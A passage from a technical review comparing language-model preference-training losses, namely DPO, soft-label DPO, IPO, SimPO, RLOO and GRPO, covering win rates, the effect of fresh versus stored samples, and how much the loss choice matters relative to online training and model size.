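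Fresh samples added about 8 points to soft-label DPO at both 8B and 70B. They added 18 points to the squared loss at 8B but only 2 at 70B. Offline DPO beat RLOO with the true judge at 70B, 81.7% to 78.5%. That comparison uses only one run per method at the chosen settings. Several RLOO runs crashed, and the online 70B runs covered only 13% of the prompts because of limited computing power.

Repeating offline training also helped. Sun and colleagues ran DPO on the 8B model for three rounds, drawing new responses from the latest policy and updating the reference each time. The model's win rate rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%, above the single-round online results. They also used additional prompts in the later rounds, so the gain did not come from repetition alone.

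Giving DPO the size of each reward gap did not help on stored responses. With two responses per prompt, soft-label DPO scored 69.1% at 8B and 78.7% at 70B, slightly below ordinary DPO. In the hand-solved examples, DPO made clear errors because it lacked this information. The exact sizes may have mattered less here because each pair contrasted the best of several responses with a random one, so most gaps may have been large.

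Sun and colleagues did not train IPO. Their squared loss on stored pairs is the closest substitute, and with two responses it trailed DPO by 7 points at 8B and 10 at 70B. But its target varies with the judge's scores, while IPO's is fixed, so IPO might have done better or worse. They also left out PPO because the framework scores whole responses and cannot represent PPO's token-level advantages.

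### How much the loss alone explains

Li estimates that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point on school mathematics, compared with about 9 for online training and 50 for model size. None of the other 19 preference losses was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

The test was too weak to show that the losses are equivalent. IPO's average lead of 2.6 points over DPO has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 5, and IPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Some changes to the loss also lowered scores substantially. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, and two GRPO variants that calculate the loss differently scored 39.6% and 5.2%, against 58.0% for the standard version.

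The RPO results also suggest an effect larger than 1 point. On stored pairs, DPO, soft-label DPO and SimPO were within about 3 points of one another at each model size, but the worst loss trailed the best by 8 points at 8B and 13 at 70B. With fresh samples and the true judge, soft-label DPO and RLOO differed by 0.7 points at 8B and 7.2 at 70B.

Li's study gives more direct evidence on how DPO and IPO compare. The gap between them never exceeded 3.2 points, and the lead switched from one method to the other between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Some of the gap may come from using the same β for both methods rather than from the shape of the loss.
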